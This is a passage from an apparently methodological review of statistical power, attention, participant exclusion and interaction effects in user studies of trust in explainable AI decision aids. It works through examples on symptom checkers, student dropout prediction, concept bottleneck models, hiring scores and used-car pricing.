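The researchers had little earlier research to go on, so they planned for a small effect (d = 0.2) and aimed for 200 people per type of explanation, "erring on the side of caution". The final groups had between 183 and 192 people.

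The goal of 800 participants was cautious compared with other trust studies, but too small to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.2. With 200 people per group, a comparison of two explanations has a 51% chance of detecting an effect that size. The shortfall may come from confusing two measures of effect size, d and f. A d of 0.2 is an f of 0.1, and a test of four groups needs nearly 1,100 people in total to detect it. Entering 0.2 as f gives only 280, which would make 800 look cautious. Woodcock and colleagues don't say which value they entered.

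They then tested the effect of explanation type separately for each disease, which halved the groups again. Among the 367 people who saw the migraine diagnosis, the explanations made no significant difference to the trust scores taken together (p = .65). For the 383 who saw the temporal arteritis diagnosis, the same test gave p = .09.

| | Policing, lay users | Symptom checker |
|---|---|---|
| Effect planned for | f = 0.25 (d = 0.5 with two groups) | d = 0.2 |
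| Target sample | 179 in total | 200 per explanation |
| Final sample | 180 | 750 |
| People per explanation in the main test | 45 | About 94 for each disease |
| Difference between two explanations detectable with 80% power | d of about 0.6 | d of about 0.4 |
| Result for trust | p = .479 | p = .65 and p = .09 |

The symptom-checker study is therefore the more informative of the two, but it was less sensitive than its researchers had planned. They acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect small differences between explanations.

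The disease did affect the same participants' trust scores, which differed significantly between migraine and temporal arteritis in three of the four explanation groups. Among those who saw no explanation, for instance, comprehension scores were almost half a standard deviation higher for migraine, a difference that groups of 94 are usually large enough to detect.

Woodcock and colleagues concluded that explanations have little impact when people already know the disease and matter more when they do not. This is plausible, because someone who recognises a migraine has little need for the chatbot's reasons. But p-values of .65 for one disease and .09 for the other do not show that the explanations worked differently. To show that, the researchers would have needed to test the interaction between explanation and disease directly.

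The contrast between the conditions was also weak. Woodcock and colleagues point out that the group given no explanation had still watched a long conversation about symptoms and read a description of the disease. For many of them, that was probably explanation enough. An extra sentence may have had a very small effect, and no realistic increase in sample size would have made that effect important.

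### Asking the same people more than once

Both experiments gave each participant only one type of explanation, whereas the Glasgow experiments gave every participant all the interfaces, which requires far fewer people. If r is the correlation between people's ratings in two conditions, the total number needed for 80% power is about 15.7 × (1 − r) / d². Detecting d = 0.4 then takes about 49 people if r = 0.5 and about 20 if r = 0.8, instead of 196.

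Published calculations show similar reductions in sample size. In an example by Bartlett and colleagues comparing a robot tutor with a human one, the required sample falls from 152 to 40. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) used the same f of 0.25 as the policing study and aimed for higher power (95%), but needed only 30 people because each of them experienced all six conditions. With separate groups, it would have needed more than 300.

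The saving depends on the correlation, which researchers usually have to guess. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the study needs 79 people instead of 49. The saving comes from comparing conditions within the same person, and collecting more ratings from each person is not a substitute. The eight rounds of the policing experiment made each person's average trust score more precise, but they could not remove the lasting differences between people in different groups. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.5, averaging eight of them reduces the standard deviation by 25%, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by only 29%.

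Repeated measurement also has a drawback, because what people learn in one condition may carry over to the next. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and half of that rise persists when people move on to a version without it. If half of the participants see the explanation first, average trust in the plain version rises by 0.1. The measured effect falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the study needs almost 80% more people to detect it. Varying the order spreads this problem evenly across participants but does not remove it.

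Carry-over is a particular risk in trust research because people's trust in a system depends partly on what they remember of its performance. Someone who learns from a confidence display that a classifier is unreliable will still remember this after the display is removed.

Participants who see several versions may also guess the hypothesis. Someone who uses an assistant that gives no reasons, and then one that does, can easily tell what the researchers are testing and may rate the second version higher to be helpful. This would create an apparent effect where there is none, and recruiting more people would make it look more certain.

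The two risks often have opposite effects. Carry-over can help to explain a null result, whereas participants who try to help the researchers make one less likely. A simple check is to compare only the first condition that each person saw, before either problem has had time to arise, though this comparison has much less power. Some experiences also can't be repeated. Woodcock and colleagues, for example, could hardly have surprised the same person four times with the same diagnosis.

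### How researchers choose their samples

Mehrotra and Woodcock and their colleagues at least explained their sample sizes, unlike most researchers in the field. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of explainable AI published between 2012 and mid-2022. In 88% of them, the researchers gave no reason for the sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88% reported no power analysis.

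A study that reports no sample-size calculation may still have had a large enough sample, and some researchers may have done the calculation without mentioning it. But the 26 studies that justified their sample sizes tended to have larger samples. Peters and Carman found 150 papers that generalised to "people" or "users" at large, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size. One of their examples of such a generalisation is the statement that explanations "do not improve trust", which presents a null result as a fact about people in general.

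Research on human-robot interaction has similar problems. Bartlett and colleagues looked at 68 papers from two conferences in 2019 and 2020 that reported experiments. Five reported a power analysis, and only three had used it to plan the sample. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) examined nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The median sample size, given for four of them, ranged from 21 to 37 people, while the effects were mostly small to moderate. Samples of that size can be adequate when each person tries every condition, but they are far too small for comparing separate groups.

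Nobody knows how many of the published findings are wrong as a result. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop at the robotics conference IEEE RO-MAN, described the scale of the replication problem as still unknown.

Some researchers now plan their sample sizes carefully, though a handful of studies can't establish how common this is. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) based its sample size on an effect of d = 0.35, which required 130 people per group, and set a target of 150 to allow for technical problems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, includes items for justifying the sample size and stating the smallest effect the evaluation could detect.

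*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a power analysis but also follows an older habit, defending its sample of 100 by comparing it with earlier studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, where the median was 20. The comparison doesn't show that 100 participants were enough, because the typical study may be too small.

Researchers still often assume a medium effect when choosing a sample size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on correcting people's misreadings of AI explanations, again used f = 0.25, which gave 53 people per condition. That was plenty for its main result, because the conditions differed enormously, but it would have been too few to detect a typical effect on trust.

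Giner-Sorolla and colleagues found more than 2,400 articles, published in less than two years, that contained a phrase such as "detect a medium effect". Cohen, who proposed the labels small, medium and large, based them on his impression of psychology and warned against applying them rigidly. A default effect size can't show whether a smaller effect would matter, though it is appealing because it looks objective.

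Copying the effect size from an earlier study is not much safer, because published effects tend to be too large. Effects from pilot studies do too, since researchers usually follow up only the promising ones. When there is no reliable earlier research, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend starting from practical consequences. For example, a hospital could ask how much an explanation would have to improve doctors' decisions to be worth the extra reading time, and the researchers could then recruit enough participants to detect an improvement of that size.

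If the budget fixes the number of participants, researchers can calculate and report the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. With two groups, 200 people in total give 80% power to detect d = 0.4, and 2,000 give the same power for d = 0.13. Reporting this is more honest than choosing an effect size afterwards to justify the sample. Researchers can also try to make the effect easier to detect by using a stronger contrast between conditions or a more reliable questionnaire.

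### Power calculated from the result

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power of their study from the effect they observed. Ingram's figure of .835 for the first Glasgow experiment is an example. Some statistical software prints this number automatically as "observed power", and reviewers sometimes ask for it.

The calculation assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. But in a given test, the observed effect and the sample size already determine the p-value, so observed power only expresses the same information on another scale. In a large two-group comparison the conversion looks like this:

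| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| .01 | 73% |
| .05 | 50% |
| .21 | 24% |
| .48 | 11% |

Any non-significant result in such a comparison therefore has an observed power below 50%, so a researcher who writes that "the effect was not significant, but power was low" is repeating the same fact. Researchers can't use observed power to tell whether the study missed a real effect, because it would be low even if the true effect were zero.

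Using observed power to defend a significant result is no better. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), an experiment on how people interact with artificial agents, reports retrospective power of 90% for one measure with a sample of 25, and describes the result as robust despite the small sample. But if chance had inflated the effect, it would have inflated the power estimate too.

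A power calculation done after an experiment can still be useful if the effect size doesn't come from that experiment's results. The 45% chance given above for the policing study assumes a rise of d = 0.4, so it would be the same if Mehrotra and colleagues had found a p-value of .01 instead of .479.

### Why small studies exaggerate

With 20 people per group, an observed difference has to be at least d = 0.64 to reach significance. If the true effect is d = 0.4, a study that measures it correctly will report a null result, and only studies that overestimate it by more than half can report a significant one.

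If researchers ran this experiment many times, the significant results would average about d = 0.8, twice the true effect. The average would be about 0.55 with 52 people per group and 0.45 with 98. Leichtmann and colleagues call this inflation the "winner's curse". Paying more attention to significant results than to null ones is enough to cause it, even if no one is dishonest.

The exaggerated estimate then makes the next study too small. A researcher who reads that explanations raise trust by d = 0.8 will calculate that 25 people per group are enough. If the true effect is 0.4, the new study will probably produce a null result and appear to contradict the first, although both measured the same effect.

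Low power also makes it more likely that a significant result is false. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues imagine 100 hypotheses, of which 30 are true. At 12% power, researchers would detect about four of the true effects, but they would also get about four false positives from the other 70 hypotheses. At 80% power, they would detect 24 true effects, with the same number of false positives.

Leichtmann and colleagues describe a case from research on trust in robots. Daniel Ullman and colleagues doubted one of their own findings because it came from only 42 people. They repeated the study three times, with 140, 200 and 396 participants, and each time failed to reproduce most of the original results. They concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

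## Studies in which participants paid little attention to the explanation

A sample that would be large enough to detect an explanation's effect if everyone read it can be too small if most participants don't. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* after they had collected their data. They had wanted to know how the presentation of an explanation affects trust in a decision aid, but many participants had hardly looked at the explanations, so they studied attention instead.

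### Predicting which students will drop out

Participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, saw data about a real Portuguese university student, such as grades, family background and debts. They predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Each participant did this for 15 students without learning the correct answers. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

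One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each piece of data had counted for or against graduation, shown as red and green highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text. The analysis covers 283 people.

Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to give a final answer after the AI's suggestion appeared, and less than five seconds in 45% of cases. These figures include the group without an explanation, so they understate the time spent on the longer formats. But the sample text that Spillner and colleagues published has about 270 words, which would take most adults about a minute to read.

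As an attention check, the researchers had also hidden an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% failed the check. Spillner and colleagues first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but later decided that the check was poor. The explanation came with the easiest student, and everyone's first choice already matched the AI's suggestion, so they had little reason to read further. Some participants may also have read the instruction and ignored it, because it contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. The 87% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people skip explanations in general.

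Participants did well at the task despite deciding quickly. Their first choices were right 65.5% of the time and their final answers 72.3%, and those who decided within two seconds were no less accurate than those who took more than 20. Spillner and colleagues infer that people must have got something useful from the suggestions and explanations. But the suggestions alone could explain this accuracy, since a participant who always copied the AI would have been right 73% of the time.

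The best clue to when people pay attention is that they took about twice as long over their final answer when the AI contradicted their first choice as when it agreed. They also took longer if they had been slow to make their first choice, perhaps because they were unsure. Neither experience with AI nor knowledge of the subject significantly affected the time they took.

When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, participants switched to it 43% of the time. The table compares each format with no explanation.

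| Explanation | People | Time before final answer | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 74 | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times as high (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 63 | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times as high |
| Text | 74 | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times as high |

Odds differ from probabilities, so multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 35% chance of switching to about 78%. The estimates are very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for text from 2.0 to 21.7. They apply to people who had never used AI, and the estimate for text falls to about 1.8 for people who had.

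A long text takes longer to read whether or not it persuades anyone, so longer reading times do not show that people changed their minds because they read more. The researchers also tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different AI from the first round, so random assignment did not make those groups comparable with the group that saw no explanation. Persuasion did not mean better judgement either, since among people new to AI who read the text version, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

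### Emails, sparrows and features that people could correct

A concept bottleneck model detects features that people can name and bases its prediction on them. For example, it might detect a white throat and a striped chest in a photograph of a bird and predict that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. Users can see which features it detected. In an interactive version, they can also correct a feature and see whether the prediction changes.

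In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested these models in two experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Some participants worked without AI. The rest saw the model's label alone, the label with six features, or the label with six features they could switch on and off.

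Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The five most accurate people in each condition won £5. Participants who had used the model then rated eight statements about trust on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust index.

In the email experiment, the index did not differ significantly between the three support conditions. Of the 87 people in the interactive condition, 31 never changed a feature. Dropping them made little difference, except that ratings of one of the eight statements then differed significantly: "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." People who had used the interactive features gave it a median rating of 3.5, compared with 4.0 in the label-only condition.

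| p-value | Emails, everyone | Emails, non-users dropped | Sparrows, everyone | Sparrows, non-users dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust index | .187 | .133 | .076 | .052 |
| "Better than a novice" | .519 | .044 | .058 | .048 |

A single significant item out of eight is less suspect here than usual, because Bogani and colleagues corrected for the eight tests and the same statement also became significant in the sparrow experiment. But they tested every statement twice, with and without the non-users, and their correction doesn't account for that. Correcting for all 16 tests would raise the p-values to about .09 and .10, although that is a strict standard because both rounds of tests used mostly the same people.

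The bigger problem is that the exclusions may have biased the comparison between conditions. Only the interactive condition had features to click, so the researchers removed people from that group and kept everyone in the other two. Someone who doubts the model has more reason to correct it, so the people who clicked may have thought less of the model from the start, and the same bias would appear in both experiments. The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of interaction is between these people and those who saw the same features but could not change them. In the email experiment, the two groups' ratings of the statement did not differ significantly (p = .872).

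Participants could also have read the features without clicking on them. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw the features but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = .047), so at least some of them must have read the features. Inattention therefore only partly explains the null result on trust. The features may have helped people catch errors without changing their opinion of the system much.

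### Offering an explanation and reading one

Participants who are randomly assigned an explanation still choose whether to read it. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* compares people who miss a subtle cue to patients who don't take their medicine. If a trial compares everyone who was prescribed a drug with everyone who wasn't, it measures the effect of prescribing the drug, which may be much smaller than the effect of taking it.

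Suppose that 40% of participants read an explanation, that reading it raises their trust by d = 0.5, and that it has no effect on the other 60%. The average effect is then:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2

A sample of 63 people per group is usually enough to detect an effect of d = 0.5. If the true effect is d = 0.2, the same sample gives only about 20% power, so a null result is the most likely outcome.

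The same dilution could have affected the email experiment, which had about 90 people in each support condition. If interactive features changed trust by d = 0.4 in everyone, a simple comparison of two groups would have about a 75% chance of detecting the difference. If the features had no effect on the 36% who never clicked, that chance would fall to about 40%.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of offering the explanation. The complier average causal effect is the effect on people who read the explanation when they get it. In the example, a researcher who knows that 40% read the explanation can calculate the complier effect by dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 0.2 by 0.4. A null result remains null after this calculation, because the same division makes the confidence interval two and a half times as wide.

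The division also assumes that an unread explanation has no effect on trust. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) warns that this kind of assumption often fails, because a treatment can affect people who fail the check. An explanation might reassure users just by being there. If it raised trust by d = 0.1 among those who never read it, the average effect would be 0.26, and dividing by 0.4 would give 0.65 for the readers instead of the true 0.5.

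### Why dropping inattentive people can mislead

One possible remedy is to analyse only the participants who paid attention. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a paper on accounting experiments, notes that some researchers recommend this to increase statistical power, while others warn that it undermines random assignment.

Excluding participants who skipped the explanation can create a false effect. Suppose the explanation does not change trust. Careful readers make up 40% of participants and give the AI an average trust rating of 3.2. The other 60% are in a hurry, skip any explanation they are shown, and give it 3.7. With random assignment, the explanation and control groups both average 3.5. If the researcher drops everyone who skipped the explanation, the explanation group's average falls to 3.2. The control group had no explanation to skip, so it keeps its hurried members and still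 averages 3.5. The explanation then falsely appears to lower trust by 0.3 points.

Dropping people who fail the check can still leave the two groups different, even if equal numbers fail in each. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons in which participants read different versions of a news story. Two of the versions had similar failure rates, 6.4% and 7.5%. But women made up 25% of those who failed with one version and 64% with the other, so dropping the failures would have removed different kinds of people from each group.

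Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how large the distortion can be. They told some participants that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which reduced support for keeping her in her job by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. They then split the sample by how close participants felt to the judge politically, which they had asked about after giving the news. Among those who felt close to her, the news seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The news had made her seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it.

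In the sparrow experiment, a related problem was that the attention check excluded many more people from some groups than from others. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people who failed the check, including 130 from the group without AI (about 60% of that group) and only nine from the interactive group (about a tenth). They suggest that people without AI were not used to seeing text on the screen and overlooked the instructions. They confirmed that their results held among the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random, but that doesn't correct for the unequal exclusions. The label-only and feature groups lost 38 and 19 people, so the exclusions may have affected the trust comparison too.

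### Measuring attention without spoiling the comparison

Researchers can safely exclude people who fail an attention check before random assignment, because the explanation cannot yet have affected who passes. The results then apply only to people attentive enough to pass, which is acceptable in a study of whether an explanation can work at all.

Such a check can't show whether people later read the explanation. To test that, researchers can ask a comprehension question, such as which piece of data counted most against the student. Asking it after the trust questionnaire keeps it from influencing the ratings. Researchers should report how many people answered correctly, but keep everyone in the main comparison.

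Studies need to test comprehension separately from attention, because people can look at a display and misunderstand it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked healthcare professionals to think aloud and wear eye-tracking glasses while they used a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Participants often misread the uncertainty in the forecasts. They generally liked the explanations of the AI's advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions. People who are thinking aloud are unlikely to ignore much of the screen, so inattention is a less convincing reason for that null result.

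Logging viewing time is less intrusive. It works well for identifying participants who could not have read an explanation, such as someone who spent three seconds on a 270-word text. It is less useful when the explanation consists of highlighting, which people can take in at a glance, and a long viewing time may only mean that the participant stepped away. A button that opens the explanation gives a clearer record of who wanted it, but will probably reduce the number of participants who see it.

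Researchers should decide how to use these measures before they see the results. The main analysis should include all participants in their assigned groups. A second analysis can estimate the effect on those who read the explanation, but researchers should state its assumptions. The dropout study also suggests a more promising subgroup, the cases in which the AI's suggestion contradicts the participant's first choice. People pay more attention to these cases, and they make their first choice before they see the explanation for the case. Selecting these cases is therefore much safer than selecting careful readers, although explanations of earlier cases could still influence a first choice.

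Incentives can increase attention, but only if reading the explanation helps people earn the reward. The £5 prize in the email and sparrow experiments went to about one person in 18, and around a third of the interactive group still never changed a feature. Paying participants for each correct answer would give everyone a reason to try.

### Real users skip explanations too

A designer could reasonably object to these measures, because users of a real product don't have to pass a comprehension test. If 60% of users ignore an explanation that has an effect of d = 0.5 on the trust of those who read it, its average effect is d = 0.2. A company deciding whether to add the explanation should care more about the average. Aronow and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers focus on the effect of assignment, which they can estimate without dropping any participants.

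This is a good argument for keeping inattentive people in the analysis, but a weaker one for treating a diluted null result as the answer for real users, because the share who read the explanation may be different outside the experiment. If 80% read it, the average effect in the example doubles to 0.4, and if 10% do, it shrinks to 0.05. Spillner and colleagues ask whether real users would behave like their participants, but they have no data from real use. An adviser who must justify a decision to a student may read much more carefully than an anonymous online participant, but may also stop reading after the first few hundred cases.

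The designer also needs to know why the average effect is small. If people read the explanation and it doesn't help them, the designer should change its content or remove it. If they never notice it, shortening it or moving it to a better place on the screen might be enough.

An explanation that most people usually skip may still be worth having if they read it when the AI contradicts them, and the dropout study suggests that they often do. An explanation is less likely to help when the user and the AI make the same mistake, because the user then has little reason to read the explanation that might have revealed it.

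## Explanations that raised trust only under some conditions

Everyone in the dropout study made a first choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas many real decision aids show their advice straight away. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to test whether the order matters. Explanations again had no significant overall effect on trust, but their effect depended on when people saw the advice.

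### Deciding before or after the advice

The researchers recruited 300 people online, and 298 finished. As before, each person judged 15 students with help from a simulated AI that was right for 11 of them. The decide-first workflow kept the earlier procedure. In the advice-first workflow, participants saw the AI's prediction immediately and answered once. Half of the people in each workflow also saw an explanation, which listed the three pieces of data that best supported the prediction and highlighted them in green or red. At the end, everyone completed a trust questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

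| Workflow | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 3.25 (SD 0.53, 78 people) | 3.09 (SD 0.78, 74 people) | −0.16 |
| Decide first | 3.20 (SD 0.57, 72 people) | 3.34 (SD 0.61, 74 people) | +0.14 |

Neither the explanation nor the workflow had a significant effect by itself, but the interaction between them was significant (β = −0.50, p < .01). In the table, the interaction is the gap between the two differences, or 0.30 points. That is about half the standard deviation of all the trust scores, so the coefficient of 0.50 is probably in standard deviations. The statistical model, which also included people's knowledge of the subject and their experience with AI, explained only 8% of the variation in trust.

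Spillner and colleagues conclude that explanations increased trust only when people decided first. A rough calculation from the published means gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.33 for the rise of 0.14 in that workflow, and −0.37 to 0.05 for the fall of 0.16 in the other. Neither change would be significant alone, and the researchers report no separate tests. There is evidence that the effect of explanations differed between the workflows, but not that explanations raised trust in one or lowered it in the other. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.59 for the interaction (p = .04), which is weaker evidence than the published p-value suggests. The published model may have been more precise because it accounted for people's knowledge.

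Participants who said they knew enough about the subject to do the task trusted the AI more (β = 0.24, p = .001). The effect of the workflow also depended on this self-reported knowledge (β = −0.22, p < .05). People who felt knowledgeable reported more trust when they decided first, while those who felt less knowledgeable reported more trust when they saw the advice first. The researchers suggest that people who could assess the data themselves found the AI more trustworthy because it confirmed their reasoning. This might also account for the result with explanations, since an explanation can only confirm reasoning that the person has already done.

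But only 29 participants said outright that they lacked the knowledge, so the result for less knowledgeable people is based on a small sample. The researchers also waited until after the task to ask participants about their knowledge. Committing to 15 answers before seeing any advice could change how knowledgeable people feel, so people who report the same knowledge in the two workflows may not be comparable.

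### How two effects can cancel out

A crossover interaction is one in which a cue has opposite effects in two conditions. With invented numbers, and equally many people in each group, a perfect crossover looks like this:

| Workflow | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Decide first | 3.4 | 3.7 | +0.3 |
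| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

The main effect of the explanation is (−0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0. That is the correct average across these two workflows, and testing 10,000 people would only make the researcher more certain of it. It would still be wrong to conclude that explanations don't affect trust, because the explanation lowers trust in one workflow and raises it in the other.

The zero also depends on how many people the researcher assigned to each workflow. If three quarters of the participants had decided first, the main effect would be 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3, or a rise of 0.15. Two laboratories that each used a different workflow would report opposite effects. Spillner and colleagues suggest that interactions like theirs could explain why research on explanations is so contradictory. That is possible, but one interaction with such a wide confidence interval is weak evidence for it.

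The study's data are close to the invented example. Averaged over the two workflows, explanations changed trust by −0.01 points, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.13. Comparing only people with and without explanations, regardless of workflow, would have produced a fairly persuasive null result.

Readers also have to check what a published "main effect" refers to, because it can mean two things, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If researchers code each condition as 0 or 1 and include the interaction in the model, the coefficient for explanations is their effect in the workflow coded 0, not the average over both workflows. People often mistake it for the average. Spillner and colleagues don't state their coding, but the cell means suggest a non-significant effect on either reading.

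### Job applicants with accurate and inaccurate scores

An explanation's effect can also depend on whether the system is right. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to assess six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%, and gave their own estimate on the same scale. For three applicants, the algorithm's score matched a benchmark obtained from graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40 points too low, so an applicant with a benchmark score of 60% got 20%.

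Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. The charts for the inaccurate scores contained visible mistakes. In one, the final grade counted strongly against an applicant whose CV showed an above-average grade. The researchers expected people to notice such conflicts and move further away from the score.

The study measured trusting behaviour as the distance between the participant's estimate and the algorithm's, with a smaller distance meaning more reliance. When the algorithm's scores were accurate, the estimates differed by about 15 points on average, and explanations had little effect. When the scores were inaccurate, the average distance was 27 points, and people who saw explanations, which were meant to expose the errors, stayed significantly closer to the wrong score (p = .006). The published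 correlation of −.17 for inaccurate scores corresponds to an effect of about d = 0.35, compared with 0.1 for accurate scores.

The interaction between explanation and accuracy was significant, F(1,216) = 7.40. Hunsicker and colleagues report p < .001, but that F value gives a p of about .007. Part of the interaction may simply reflect that accurate scores were already close to the answers people would have given unaided, so an explanation had less room to move their answers closer to the scores.

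Participants also rated how much they trusted the algorithm from 1 to 5 after each applicant, but explanations were almost unrelated to these ratings, with correlations of −.05 for accurate scores and −.01 for inaccurate ones. The confidence intervals exclude a rise in trust of more than about d = 0.17 for accurate scores and 0.25 for inaccurate ones.

This is one of the more informative null results for trust, because it can't be attributed to either of two common causes, an insensitive measure or a manipulation that had no effect. The trust rating was sensitive to accuracy, averaging 2.97 after accurate scores and 2.53 after inaccurate ones. People who saw explanations also felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale, p < .001). They relied more on the inaccurate scores, but reported no more trust than other participants.

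### Separating right advice from wrong advice

A cue that calibrates trust can leave the average unchanged even if its effects on right and wrong advice differ in size. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time. A new display makes people follow right advice 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice 30 points less often. The change in the compliance rate is:

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0

In a task with two options, people make the correct choice 15 percentage points more often with the display, although this measure makes it look useless. Following good advice more often accounts for 7.5 points of the gain, and rejecting bad advice more often accounts for the other 7.5.

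Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough either. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time, and a display makes people follow its advice 10 points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points, but their judgement hasn't improved, and the same change would make them less accurate with an aid that was usually wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI with 75% accuracy gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants saw written explanations.

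| Measure | Overall verdict only | With the two further verdicts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% | .004 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% | .040 |

The loss in accuracy on wrong advice partly cancelled out the gain on right advice, so overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .074, one-sided test). A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have reported a null result and missed that people had become more willing to follow the AI's advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

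The effect came from cars on which the two further verdicts agreed, where showing the verdicts cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases, which means agreement reassured participants even though it did not make the AI's advice more likely to be right.

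Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007), while the rate at which they rejected wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%, p = .515). However, the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p ≈ .4), and the researchers explicitly warn against concluding that explanations helped people recognise good advice.

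Hunsicker and colleagues' results differ in detail because explanations mattered mainly when the scores were wrong. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations increased reliance mostly on trials where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Explanations did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong in any of the three experiments.

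Researchers therefore need to report at least two results, how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). If participants make a first choice before they see the advice, two more precise measures are available, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the studies they reviewed:

- *relative AI reliance*: how often people whose first choice was wrong switch to the AI's correct answer
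- *relative self-reliance*: how often people whose first choice was right keep it when the AI is wrong

These measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who happens to think like the AI can have a high compliance rate without relying on it.

Measuring reliance by asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has two drawbacks. First, it can leave very few useful cases. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the AI was wrong about four students, so each person had at most four chances to show self-reliance. Second, asking for a first choice may change the behaviour that the researchers want to measure. In the same experiment, people accepted wrong advice significantly more often when they had decided first, although earlier research had suggested that deciding first would protect them.

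Rated trust needs the same separation, so participants must rate their trust after each case or block of cases. Hunsicker and colleagues collected such ratings, but the graduation experiment had only one questionnaire at the end.

### Why interactions need so many people

The statistics make these questions expensive. Suppose N people take part in an experiment with two factors, such as explanation and workflow, and a quarter of them are in each of the four groups. If σ is the standard deviation within groups, the main effect of the explanation compares two halves of the sample, and its standard error is:

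√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction compares the explanation's effect in one workflow with its effect in the other. All four group means enter the calculation separately, each based on only a quarter of the people:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an estimated interaction is twice that of the main effect. Halving it takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect with the same power takes four times the sample. Gelman thinks it reasonable to expect many interactions to be half the size of the main effect, and detecting those takes 16 times the sample. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for an interaction half its size, and the estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average.

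The number of people needed to detect an interaction depends on its shape. In the table, effects are in standard deviations, and the last two columns give the total sample size needed for 80% power.

| Effect when deciding first | Effect with advice first | Main effect | Interaction | People for main effect | People for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 196 | About 3,140 |
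| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 196 | 196 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | No number is enough | 196 |

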